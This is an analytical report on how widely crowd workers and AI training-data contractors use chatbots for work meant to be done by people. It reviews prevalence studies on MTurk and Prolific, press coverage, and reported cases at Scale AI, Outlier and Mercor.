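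Neither of the prevalence studies told workers to avoid language models. The instructions ended by saying that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them, which a worker could easily have taken as a reason to use ChatGPT. CloudResearch similarly says that some of its own participants may regard AI as a way to improve their contribution. The use was still unsanctioned, since the researchers expected human work, but it does not show that a third of workers would break an explicit rule. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating model use with cheating. However, a ban would probably not have prevented most of the use. In their prevention experiment, estimated use was still 24% among workers who were directly asked not to use AI and faced no other obstacle.

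The Prolific study shows that the MTurk result was not unique to MTurk, but the rates on the two platforms may have differed. Both studies report a figure of 33%, with a stricter threshold for MTurk. At the same 50% threshold, the estimates are 46% for MTurk and 33.3% for Prolific. That gap could be due to chance, because there were so few MTurk summaries, or to the classifiers' different training examples. In 2025, when Xu and Malkin ran one survey on both platforms, their rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. A rate from either platform in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to a third platform, or to the same platform a few years later.

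### How the press stretched the result

Most of these limits went unmentioned as the MTurk figure spread. In a social media post on 14 June 2023, reproduced in Futurism's *Snake Eats Tail*, Horta Ribeiro described the figure as the share of "crowd workers on MTurk" who had used language models "in a text production task". The post mentions the kind of task, but a reader could think the figure describes MTurk's whole workforce rather than the study's 44 workers.

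Other accounts left out that the estimate was for a summarising task. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished said that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI tools "when carrying out their tasks". It listed labelling images, rating advertisements and answering survey questions as typical work, but the study had examined none of these. CloudResearch argued that the problem was smaller, but wrote that one preprint had put AI use "in survey research" at nearly 50%. This is almost certainly the MTurk study, which contained no survey. The Decoder was more careful. It led with "almost half", the result at the loose threshold, but applied that figure only to the summaries and gave the full range further down.

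Meyer (2023) went further in the *Fortune* article *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*. After describing people who label clothing in photographs, he wrote that many contractors doing "this sort of labeling" on MTurk had started using AI to do their work. He relied on a colleague's newsletter from the day before. But ChatGPT did not accept images until late September 2023, so a worker could not have pasted a photograph into it in June, when the article appeared.

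The researchers are partly responsible for these readings. In their preprint, they acknowledge that the result might not apply to other tasks, but they also conclude that machines already produce text data from crowdsourcing "to a large extent". In the 2025 article, they argue that the findings apply broadly to crowdsourcing because workers would soon use models for multiple-choice questions and for marking up images, if they weren't already. They give reasons for this forecast, such as better models and workers' financial incentives, but they did not measure model use on either kind of task.

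News coverage also applied the figure to the people who train AI systems. Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI* repeats a headline and opening from *MIT Technology Review*. The opening says that a significant proportion of people paid to train AI models "may be" handing that work to AI, but the headline omits that caution. The worry was reasonable, because MTurk workers did label data for AI companies. But the workers in the study wrote their summaries for research on crowd work, and the study gives no rate for data contractors, whom vendors supervise more closely.

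## What rates have been measured on research platforms since then?

Since 2023, researchers have mostly measured language model use among people answering surveys, a more typical job on research platforms than summarising medical abstracts. The measured rates range from 1% of submissions to 84% of participants. Part of that spread comes from differences between platforms, and much of the rest comes from what each study counted and how. The rates show little sign of rising steadily over time.

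### The same survey on two platforms

The clearest comparison between platforms comes from Xu and Malkin, who ran a survey on drones and privacy on both Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They wrote it to resemble ordinary privacy research. Participants imagined that a delivery drone's camera had recorded their face and number plate in public, and later the inside of their bedroom. They said how comfortable they would feel and explained in their own words what the operator should do with the footage. The survey took about five minutes and paid $1.25, or $15 an hour.

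All participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. MTurk participants also needed at least 100 approved tasks, so that their approval rates weren't based on only a few. The consent form stated that the researchers would record typing and clicks, which may have put off some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin wanted to count everyone who had a model's help with at least one open answer, even if the model only corrected the grammar. In practice, they counted anyone whose pasting matched one of their rules or who admitted using AI.

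By this measure, 4 of the 50 Prolific participants (8%) and 41 of the 49 MTurk participants (83.7%) were suspected users. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (2% to 19% for Prolific and 70% to 93% for MTurk), but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

Xu and Malkin expected more model use in a longer survey, because tired or bored participants might turn to a chatbot. They gave another 50 Prolific participants a ten-minute version with three more open questions and eight more multiple-choice ones, at the same hourly rate. Only one of the 50 was a suspected user (2%, with an interval from 0% to 11%). The threshold for suspicion stayed at three pastes, which was if anything easier to reach in the longer survey because participants had more chances to paste.

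The difference between 8% and 2% could easily be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an effect of length only if the longer version raised the rate to roughly 30%, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Xu and Malkin suspect that a very long survey with many compulsory open questions would tempt even well-meaning participants to use AI. The two groups together had 5 suspected users out of 100, with an interval from 2% to 11%, which is the study's best figure for an ordinary survey on Prolific. This figure excludes a third Prolific group, whom the researchers asked not to use AI.

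### What does the MTurk figure measure?

It isn't clear that the 49 MTurk accounts belonged to 49 people working separately, so the result may not mean that five in six workers had a chatbot's help. Twenty of the accounts (40.8%) came from internet addresses that differed only in the last of their four numbers. None of the Prolific participants' addresses were related in this way. One person or group may have been running several accounts, although customers of the same VPN service can also have neighbouring addresses.

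The interval from 70% to 93% assumes 49 independent participants, so it is too narrow if some accounts had the same owner. But linked accounts alone cannot explain the high rate. Even if all 20 linked accounts were suspected users, 21 of the other 29 accounts (72%) would still be suspected users.

Many of the suspected users also seem to have paid little attention. Across both platforms, 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin gave the same question to three current chatbots, and all three answered it correctly. So the suspected users, nearly all of whom were on MTurk, probably did not hand the whole survey to a chatbot. More likely, many clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly, or had a script do it, and pasted in text only where the survey required writing.

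Careless clicking also makes the MTurk admissions hard to interpret. Xu and Malkin report that 38.8% of participants across their MTurk groups said they used AI, but that figure matches only the group that could paste freely (19 of 49). In the group whose survey page blocked pasting, 31.4% said so, which brings the total to 35 of 100.

MTurk had a reputation for bad data long before chatbots. In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, a post for MTurk's competitor CloudResearch, Moss recalls a "bot scare" on MTurk in 2018 and describes how workers at click farms, operations that complete online tasks in bulk for money, later adopted language models to get past open-ended questions. The pasting rules cannot distinguish a click farm from an ordinary worker who uses ChatGPT, or a chatbot's answer from a stock answer saved in a file.

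The 83.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much suspect text a researcher would have received from MTurk in the summer of 2025, but a poor estimate of how often genuine workers use a chatbot. Some of the same people may have moved to other platforms since MTurk closed.

### Three estimates near a third

A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported model use in text-heavy crowd work at close to one third. Several studies have reported similar figures, but they measured different things. In the 2023 Prolific study, a classifier attributed about a third of the medical summaries to a model.

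In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. This is the share of participants who had ever done so. The researchers promised that admitting to model use would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies. Stanford's business school reports that 40% of the participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

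In contrast, none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI on the survey they had just taken. People may find it easier to admit that they used AI in the past than that they used it on a job they have not yet been paid for. But part of the difference is probably real, since someone who has used a chatbot on a survey before did not necessarily use one on this survey.

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether each open-ended survey answer was AI-generated. In three surveys run after ChatGPT's release, the model flagged 48.7% of answers on MTurk in July 2023, 18.2% on Prolific in March 2024 and 24.8% on MTurk in June 2024, an average of 30.6%. It also flagged between 1% and 14% of answers in each of four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT, and these were almost certainly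 false positives.

The 30.6% is the plain average of those three percentages, none of which is especially close to it. The July 2023 survey contained more answers than the other two combined, and counting every answer equally gives 39%.

Correcting for false positives gives a true rate between 5% and 17% for the Prolific survey, depending on which of the 2021 surveys it most resembles. This assumes GPT-3.5 detected every model-written answer. If it missed some, the true rate was higher.

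Zhang, Katoh and Pei's second method was to have language models answer the survey questions, then look for participants' answers that closely resembled the models'. At a strict setting, 2.1% of the later answers matched, compared with 0.2% of those from 2021. At a looser setting, the figures were 5.5% and 1.6%. This method produces fewer false alarms, but it misses answers from participants who gave a chatbot different instructions or edited what it wrote.

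Text similarity has also produced a higher estimate. Stafford, Preston and Pike (2024) used it to identify roughly 21% of participants in online focus groups as possible language model users, as Xu and Malkin report. Xu and Malkin add that the 30% estimate came from a similar approach. That estimate actually came from GPT-3.5's verdicts, and the similarity method produced a much lower one.

### Copying, pasting and researchers' impressions

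Rilla and colleagues reported a figure of 45% from a Prolific pilot, but it counts all copying and pasting, so it is only an upper bound on model use that involves copying and pasting. They describe the pilot as an illustration of the problem and do not offer it as a measurement of how common model use is.

Only 4.7% of the about 1,000 participants in the main study tried to copy or paste. The page blocked these attempts but still recorded them, so blocking alone should not have reduced the share who tried at least once. The main study also had checks for bots, which may have kept some participants out or made them more cautious, and the two samples may have differed. An instruction hidden in white text, to include the word "hazelnut" in answers, caught 1.6% of participants. The true rate could be higher, because a few participants who had passed every check submitted identical nonsense.

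Xu and Malkin's data also show how much the measured rate depends on the choice of rule. Their published counts imply that at most 22 of the 150 Prolific participants copied or pasted anything, and only five met the stricter rules.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 said they had seen answers written by a model, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. Experienced researchers may be better at recognising a model's writing, but they have probably also run more studies and so had more chances to encounter it.

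Even if only 1% of answers come from a model, a researcher who collects 100 answers has a 63% chance of receiving at least one model-written answer. Together with the higher figure for experienced researchers, this suggests that many of the other 56 received such answers without recognising them.

Model-written answers are easy to miss when reviewers aren't looking for them. Coders for Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* sorted answers from a November 2024 survey of American adults, and at first they classed the ones that looked model-written as relevant to the question. Pew added a "probable AI" category afterwards.

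Self-selection biases the results in the other direction. Velutharambath and colleagues recruited volunteers, largely through the natural language processing community, and acknowledge that researchers who see model use as a problem were more likely to take part. Of the 44 respondents who had observed model use, 41 had expected it before they collected their data.

### Automated agents

In the largest measurement of 2026, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and looked for agents that complete whole surveys. Their detection tool flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. They also found signs of people using chatbots, especially on open-ended or difficult questions, and call this consistent with other recent work.

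Even the respondents flagged on MTurk may not have been language model agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that they did badly on consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas three real agents outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon thinks the flagged respondents were mostly scripted bots of a kind that has existed for decades.

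Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and two of the authors work there. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had previously shown that an agent could pass standard survey checks, declined to collaborate and objects that outside researchers cannot test the tool. In its trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. With so few human surveys, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, so the few detections outside MTurk may all be mistakes. The participants had high approval ratings, so the result may not hold for new or poorly rated accounts. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the study to argue that the threat is, for now, largely hypothetical on the platforms researchers use.

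Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share of participants who failed their tests for AI ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But a failed test does not prove that an agent took the survey, because a person who consulted a chatbot or answered carelessly might also fail. People in a room with a researcher are probably more attentive than anonymous participants online, so the false positive rate on the platforms is probably higher than 2.4%.

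In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) cite both studies as evidence that agents are still rare on most platforms, but warn that free agents that run on a participant's own computer could make them more common.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | Date of data | Platform | Task | Method | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
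| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | MTurk | Summarising abstracts | Trained classifier | Summaries | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | Trained classifier | Summaries | 28% to 35% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | From December 2022 | Prolific | Any study taken | ChatGPT histories | Submissions by regular ChatGPT users | 1% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | July 2023 | MTurk | Energy survey | GPT-3.5's verdict | Open answers | 48.7% |
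| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | March 2024 | Prolific | Software survey | GPT-3.5's verdict | Open answers | 18.2% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | June 2024 | MTurk | Cyberbullying survey | GPT-3.5's verdict | Open answers | 24.8% |
| Stafford and colleagues | Published 2024 | Online focus groups | Group discussion | Text similarity | Participants | About 21% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Published 2025 | Prolific | Past open questions | Self-report | Participants who had ever used a model | 34% |
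| Rilla and colleagues | Published 2025 | Prolific | Open question in a pilot | Any copying or pasting | Participants | Up to 45% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | Pasting rules or self-report | Participants | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Ten-minute survey | Pasting rules or self-report | Participants | 2% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk | Five-minute survey | Pasting rules or self-report | Participants | 83.7% |
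| Velutharambath and colleagues | August 2025–March 2026 | Several | Free-text studies | Researchers' recollection | Researchers who had noticed use | 44% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Published 2026 | MTurk | Survey | Check for agents | Respondents | 11% to 16% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Published 2026 | Nine others | Survey | Check for agents | Respondents | 1% or less |
| Chen and colleagues | Published 2026 | Seven platforms | Survey | Tests for AI | Participants | 6% to 41% |

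Platform is the only cause of the differences in these rates that a study has isolated fairly well. Xu and Malkin used the same survey, pay and detection rules on both platforms, and found about ten times as many suspected language model users on MTurk. Averaging the MTurk rates in the table with the others would therefore give a misleading figure for crowd workers in general.

Outside MTurk, the largest apparent conflict is that 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model, but Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in 1% of submissions. Both can be true, because the 34% includes anyone who reported using a model even once. If everyone took the same number of surveys and those participants used a model on 3% of theirs, about 1% of all submissions would involve a model.

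Estimates also depend heavily on the detection method. Of the 198 Prolific answers in Zhang, Katoh and Pei's study, GPT-3.5 flagged 18%, GPT-4o mini 29% and GPT-4 62%. The similarity method flagged 2.5% at its looser setting and none at its stricter one. GPT-4's figure is the easiest to dismiss, because the model also flagged an average of 42% of answers in the surveys from 2021. The sensitivity of the other methods is unknown, so choosing among their estimates is partly a guess.

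The type of task probably matters too, although no study has compared tasks on one platform with a single method. A chatbot saves much less effort on a short opinion about drones than on a summary of a clinical trial. Differences in task would help explain why estimates on Prolific fell from about a third to about 5% in two years, even though chatbots became better and more popular over that time. The change in detection method and Prolific's screening of participants may also account for some of the fall.

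For the same reasons, the table cannot show a trend. The MTurk figures go from 48.7% to 24.8% to 83.7% between 2023 and 2025, but the first two come from different surveys and the third from a different method. Sehgal and colleagues tracked the same kind of record over time and detected no rise.

Nearly all of these studies covered written answers or agents that took whole surveys. Sehgal and colleagues included whatever their participants did on Prolific, but none of the studies gives a separate rate for choosing the better of two chatbot answers or marking an answer against a rubric. Those are the jobs AI companies buy from data contractors.

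## What is known about contractors who produce training data for AI companies?

Nobody has published a measured rate of language model use at a data vendor. The public evidence is a handful of news reports from 2023 to 2026, which cite mostly anonymous sources. The reports establish that some contractors used chatbots to do work meant for Google's and OpenAI's models, and that vendors have removed people for it. They are much weaker evidence of how many contractors do this, because on that question they rely almost entirely on workers' impressions of other workers.

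### A Kenyan annotator in 2023

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), a joint article for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, was an early account. It appeared on 20 June 2023, about a week after the MTurk study began to make headlines. Dzieza interviewed annotators, people who label and rate data for AI systems. One Kenyan annotator told him that he had stopped following the rules after losing access to his account without learning why. He now ran several accounts in several countries and worked wherever the pay was best. He said that ChatGPT let him finish $10 tasks in minutes and that his work earned high marks for quality. When they spoke, he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026).

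This man says he delegated the entire rating task to ChatGPT. His account is a single self-report, but he had little to gain by inventing it. His claim about high marks is also plausible, because ChatGPT's scores would often be close to a careful person's, and a reviewer who sees only seven numbers has little else to judge by.

His several accounts would make people like him harder to count, since a vendor that caught him on four accounts might record four offenders. Such accounts are easy to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how reporters using a false identity found a dealer who claimed to receive ten fraudulent Outlier accounts a day, ready for work. Another dealer offered to sell them an account for $70. This is evidence of identity fraud, not AI use, but a vendor will struggle to find out whether a worker uses AI if it doesn't know who is doing the task.

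### Scale AI's work for Google

The best documentary evidence concerns Scale AI, which supplied Google with training data until the two companies parted in 2025, after Meta bought 49% of Scale. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about a Scale programme called "Bulba Experts", in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts what *Inc.* found. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what Scale's documents called spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". (Landymore calls this an 11-month period, but the dates are at least a year apart.)

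The "thought process" was presumably the reasoning an expert had to write to explain an answer. If so, the spammers used a chatbot to write the part of the task that required the most expertise.

Scale's staff wrote these documents to run a project, long before a reporter asked about them, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The staff also advised supervisors to check submissions with the detector ZeroGPT, which suggests that generated text was a regular problem. But generated text was only one of three kinds of spam on the list, and Landymore does not report how much of the spam it made up.

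The rest of the *Inc.* report relies on people's memories. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because Scale could not catch them all, and that some of those it caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved submissions, said that nobody checked whether contractors had the degrees a project required. The manager also recalled that another team at Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. That figure is the closest to a count in any of these reports, but it cannot be used to calculate a rate of language model use because it covers spammers of every kind and the size of the whole group is unknown.

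Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne told *Inc.* that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). In that statement, he did not specify the inaccuracies or deny that contractors had submitted generated text, and his reference to removing spam suggests that Scale had received some.

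The dispute is therefore about how much of this text Google received. The queue manager said there were too few people to track down the spammers. Someone in that job would know what passed the first review, though perhaps not what Scale filtered out later. Scale could also have paid for a submission and then discarded it, so payment doesn't show that Google received the text. But Scale had just lost Google as a customer and had a strong reason to assure its other customers that its data was clean. Neither account includes figures that an outsider could check.

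Business Insider also reported on spreadsheets about Scale workers accused of cheating. Like the *Inc.* documents, these were internal records, which makes them better evidence than a former employee's recollection that cheating was a problem. But "cheating" can mean things other than using a chatbot. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale's platforms, forbid contractors to share passwords, open several accounts, buy or sell accounts, misstate their location or experience, or exploit the tools to inflate their pay. A worker could be listed for any of these, and may be listed only on suspicion.

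### When the client asks for ChatGPT

Contractors on Scale's work for Google had instructions to compare answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with answers from ChatGPT. This case is harder to classify, and Scale and Google both deny that ChatGPT's answers were used to train Google's models.

The client had ordered the comparison itself, so that use of ChatGPT was sanctioned. A developer has to show people answers from both chatbots to find out whether its own is better than a competitor's. The contractors were not delegating their work to ChatGPT either, provided that they read both answers and judged for themselves. ChatGPT wrote one of the answers they judged, as it does when contractors rate answers on OpenAI's projects.

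The importance of these comparisons depends on how Google uses the results. If a contractor prefers ChatGPT's answer to a tax question over Bard's, Google could record that preference as an ordinary measure of performance. It could also use the result to decide which kinds of question Bard needed more training on. Or it could train Bard to imitate ChatGPT's answer, in which case Bard would be learning from a competitor's model, although a human chose the example. The companies deny doing the last of these, but as with Scale's safeguards, no outsider can verify this.

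The denial may not cover text that contractors borrow from ChatGPT. A contractor who reads a good ChatGPT answer just before writing or correcting one for Bard may reuse its structure, examples or whole phrases, perhaps without noticing. If the developer trains on what the contractor wrote, some of ChatGPT's writing goes into the training data even though nobody chose to put it there.

Projects like this one also make cheating harder to identify. A ChatGPT window on a contractor's screen is suspicious on most assignments but may be part of the job on a comparison project. Anyone counting language model use at a vendor would first need to know each project's instructions.

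### The workers who spoke to *New Scientist*

In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in *New Scientist* that several people paid to train AI models had admitted to having chatbots do the work. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes the opening of his article, which calls the practice "seemingly widespread". He calls his sources Alice, Bob and Carol.

HuffPost Greece reports that Alice uses ChatGPT for training tasks and doesn't feel guilty about it. She believes the practice is very common. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules about AI and was visibly trying to catch people who broke them, but she doubted that any could stop the practice. She thinks only careless users get caught, because anyone who knows the usual signs of a chatbot's writing can tell the chatbot to avoid them.

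Alice's account is good evidence of her own conduct and the rules her employers gave her, but weaker evidence of how many others do the same. Contractors mostly work alone at home, so she can't have watched many of them, and people who break a rule may well overestimate how many others break it. If her remark about careless users is right, a vendor's count of the people it has caught will be well below the number who used a model.

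Bob worked for Outlier, according to the passages of the article that Infrapink, a forum user, copied out. He used AI against the rules in his first role there, and Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He reviewed screenshots that Outlier took of contractors' desktops at random moments. He told *New Scientist* that he could see ChatGPT open in another tab or minimised, and that some people even had desktop folders whose names revealed their AI use.

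This is the only account in which someone describes looking systematically at other contractors' screens. It supports the claim that several people at Outlier used chatbots during working hours. But in the published excerpts, Bob doesn't say how many screenshots he checked or how many showed a chatbot. Seeing that a contractor had a chatbot open also isn't enough to tell whether they pasted in the whole task, checked the meaning of a word or asked about something unrelated to work.

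Bob also said that managers' stance wavered, from "light tolerance to outright banning". If a team leader tells contractors that a little ChatGPT is fine, they may reasonably think they have permission. The use could still be unsanctioned, because the AI company that pays for human work may not know that the team leader allowed it. His account also suggests that vendors don't always enforce their rules strictly, but one former employee's impression is weak evidence, and the company may have changed its practices since.

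By her own account, Carol's use of language models grew over time. At first she did the work herself and used a model only to check it for breaches of the project's guidelines, because she was afraid of losing her income. After a while, she found it easier to put everything through a model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help create the scenario and another to help produce the accompanying files. She said she felt somewhat guilty. A client who paid for a realistic human scenario would be getting one that was at least partly written by a chatbot.

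All three contractors admitted to using chatbots on the job, which makes their statements about themselves fairly credible. But they were not a random sample, because a contractor who has never done this has no story to offer a reporter. It would therefore be unsurprising for all three to be users whether the true rate was 5% or 80%.

### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

The most recent report also has the widest range of evidence. On 22 September 2026, Cox published internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. He had reported on one of those projects, Project Lily, the week before. According to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the project employs hundreds of contractors, and some of the ChatGPT conversations they read contain sensitive personal information.

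All three contractors confirmed that reviewers are banned from using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor reported seeing AI use "all the time", called it the surest way to get removed quickly, and added that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

One contractor admitted to using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models, and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. The letter mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work. "Authenticity" could also refer to a false identity or copied text, so the letter alone wouldn't prove that the contractor used AI. Together with the admission, it is the best evidence of an individual case in any of these reports.

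Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, and the company's response supports the contractors' account. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company enforces its ban on language models, invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and immediately removes any expert from a project once it has confirmed that they used AI to complete a task. The spokesperson did not say how often this happens but did not dispute that it does, and the company had nothing to gain by admitting a problem on the record. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

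The word "tons" could describe almost any rate. In a group of 5,000, 50 people caught would be 1% and 500 would be 10%, and a contractor who kept hearing about dismissals might describe either as "tons". The number of people caught is also a poor measure of how many used a model.

Contractors often post a piece of work in a Slack channel and ask "Is this AI?", and one source told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But people post work that already looks suspicious, so the share of positive answers is weak evidence of how much ordinary work is AI-generated. The colleagues who answer are also guessing from the text, and they rarely learn whether they were right.

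Cox does not link the dismissals to Project Lily in particular. If contractors on that project do use outside chatbots, this would threaten users' privacy as well as the quality of the ratings. A contractor who pastes a real user's conversation into another company's chatbot gives that user's private information to a company the user never dealt with.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and picked answers at random, or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. They did this without a language model, so a client who notices poor ratings can't conclude that a chatbot made them. A contractor who submits a chatbot's ratings would probably agree with honest colleagues more often than this one did, and so be harder to notice.

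### Other vendors and their rules

The reports name only Scale, with its platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and Mercor. Alice's remark about every company she had worked for suggests that the practice is not limited to them. There seem to be no comparable reports about Surge AI, Turing, Handshake AI (which recruits students, graduates and professionals for training projects) or GlobalLogic (which supplies Google with people to rate its chatbot's answers). Workers at GlobalLogic have described having ten minutes for each task, which is a reason to use a chatbot but not evidence that anyone did.

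The lack of reports doesn't mean that these vendors have less of a problem. Journalists depend on sources who will break confidentiality agreements, and Scale attracted special attention in 2025 because of Meta's investment. A vendor may have few leaks because few of its contractors cheat, because its former employees are loyal, or because the press is less interested in it.

The published rules of iMerit, another vendor, prohibit text written by a language model and require contributors to submit only their own work. According to its *AI Training & Integrity*, iMerit removes people from a project if it detects such text during selection, but they can appeal and provide more information. Outlier tells contributors to "complete tasks with integrity" and warns that breaking its guidelines can lead to removal from tasks or a disabled account.

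Such rules show that vendors consider language model use enough of a risk to forbid it, but not how common it is, since a sensible company would ban it even if nobody had yet tried it. Because the rule is written down, an iMerit contributor who has a chatbot write an answer can't claim that nobody told them not to, as some of the crowd workers who summarised medical abstracts in 2023 could have.

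### Why has nobody published a rate?

Vendors probably have much of the data they would need to estimate how much their contractors use language models. Researchers from DiPLab and Reversing.Works examined Outlier with the help of 35 European contributors in 12 countries, who shared their computers' network traffic. According to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, their October 2026 report found that Outlier's monitoring included keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots. Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works said the record of clicks and mouse movements was about as detailed as a video of the screen. This system cannot track contributors on other websites, so it would not directly record a visit to ChatGPT. But it could show a long answer appearing without any typing, which is close to what Xu and Malkin looked for in their survey.

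With such records, Outlier could estimate the share of written answers that contributors pasted in for each project, then check a sample by hand. Ratings would be harder to assess because contributors only click. An estimate for written work alone would still be far better than anything now available. Outlier says it has more than 900,000 registered experts in 52 countries, but the public evidence about how they use language models comes from a few former workers and some internal documents.

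Vendors charge for human expertise, so publishing a measurement of their experts' chatbot use would be bad for business. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer to help train AI systems, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. If a vendor announced that a chatbot had written a tenth of its experts' answers, its customers would ask for a refund on that tenth and question the rest. They could also switch to a competitor that had disclosed nothing.

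AI companies also have reasons not to publish how often their contractors use language models. They treat their training data as a trade secret, and a company that reported a high rate would be admitting that some of its "human feedback" came from a chatbot, possibly a competitor's. It would gain little by publishing, because it can privately demand better checks from its vendors. It may well have seen internal estimates already.

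Research platforms advertise low rates of language model use and no data vendor has done the same, but this is only weak evidence that vendors' rates are higher. Prolific, for instance, has publicly cited the study of automated agents that it funded. It sells to thousands of researchers, whom it can reach only through public claims, whereas a data vendor has a few large customers and can show them its figures under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a low figure would also lead people to ask how many users the vendor had missed, and a full answer would tell contractors what to hide.

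## Why do workers use language models, and on which tasks?

A crowd worker who gets a fixed sum per task earns more per hour if she finishes sooner. Using a chatbot pays whenever the time it saves is worth more than the earnings she can expect to lose by it:

**value of the time saved > chance of getting caught × earnings lost if caught**

In the 2023 MTurk study, a summary paid $1 and took about four minutes. If a chatbot cut the work to one minute, a worker who could fill the other three with tasks paying $15 an hour would gain 75 cents per summary. If getting caught would cost her $500 in future earnings, the threat would deter her only if the risk per task exceeded 0.15% (0.75 / 500), or about one task in 670. At exactly that risk, using a chatbot for 100 summaries would save her $75 worth of time and carry a 14% chance of getting caught at least once.

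The result depends heavily on how much she has to lose. If the client can only refuse to pay for the summary, she loses $1, and the risk would have to exceed 75% to deter her. Someone who spreads the same work over four accounts loses $125 when one closes, so the break-even risk rises to 0.6%. The Kenyan annotator whom Dzieza interviewed in 2023 was in roughly this position.

Higher pay deters model use less than one might expect. If every task on the platform paid a fifth more, the three minutes and the lost earnings would both be worth a fifth more, so the break-even risk would stay at 0.15%. A raise makes a difference mainly if the worker could not earn as much elsewhere. Of the 127 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues how model use affects research, only two volunteered the opinion that workers use models less when the pay is fair, the task is meaningful or the time allowed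 is realistic.

### Do users actually save time?

Participants suspected of using chatbots took longer to finish Xu and Malkin's drone survey than other participants (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin had expected them to be faster. The five-minute survey paid $1.25, so those times work out to about $7.40 and $12.10 an hour. If chatbots caused the difference, workers who used them to earn more would have earned less per hour.

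However, this is nearly a comparison of two platforms. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific. MTurk workers may have been slower for reasons unrelated to chatbots. For example, some may have worked on several surveys at once, which can increase hourly earnings even though each survey takes longer.

Xu and Malkin suggest that people overestimate how much time AI saves them, as earlier research found software developers do. Even so, the financial motive would remain, because workers decide based on the time they expect to save. They may also care more about saving effort than saving time.

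Using a chatbot may save little time on short survey answers. A typical 12-word answer takes 18 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Copying the question into a chatbot, waiting for the reply and pasting it back could easily take as long.

The summarising experiments on Prolific give better evidence that workers weigh effort than that they weigh the risk of getting caught. Veselovsky and colleagues found less model use when they made it more laborious to get the text into a chatbot. But workers who knew that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on crowd platforms were no less likely to use a model (the estimate was 1.6 percentage points higher, well within chance). This is only a weak test of whether the risk of getting caught matters, because workers could know about the tracking without expecting to lose money.

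### What crowd workers say about their reasons

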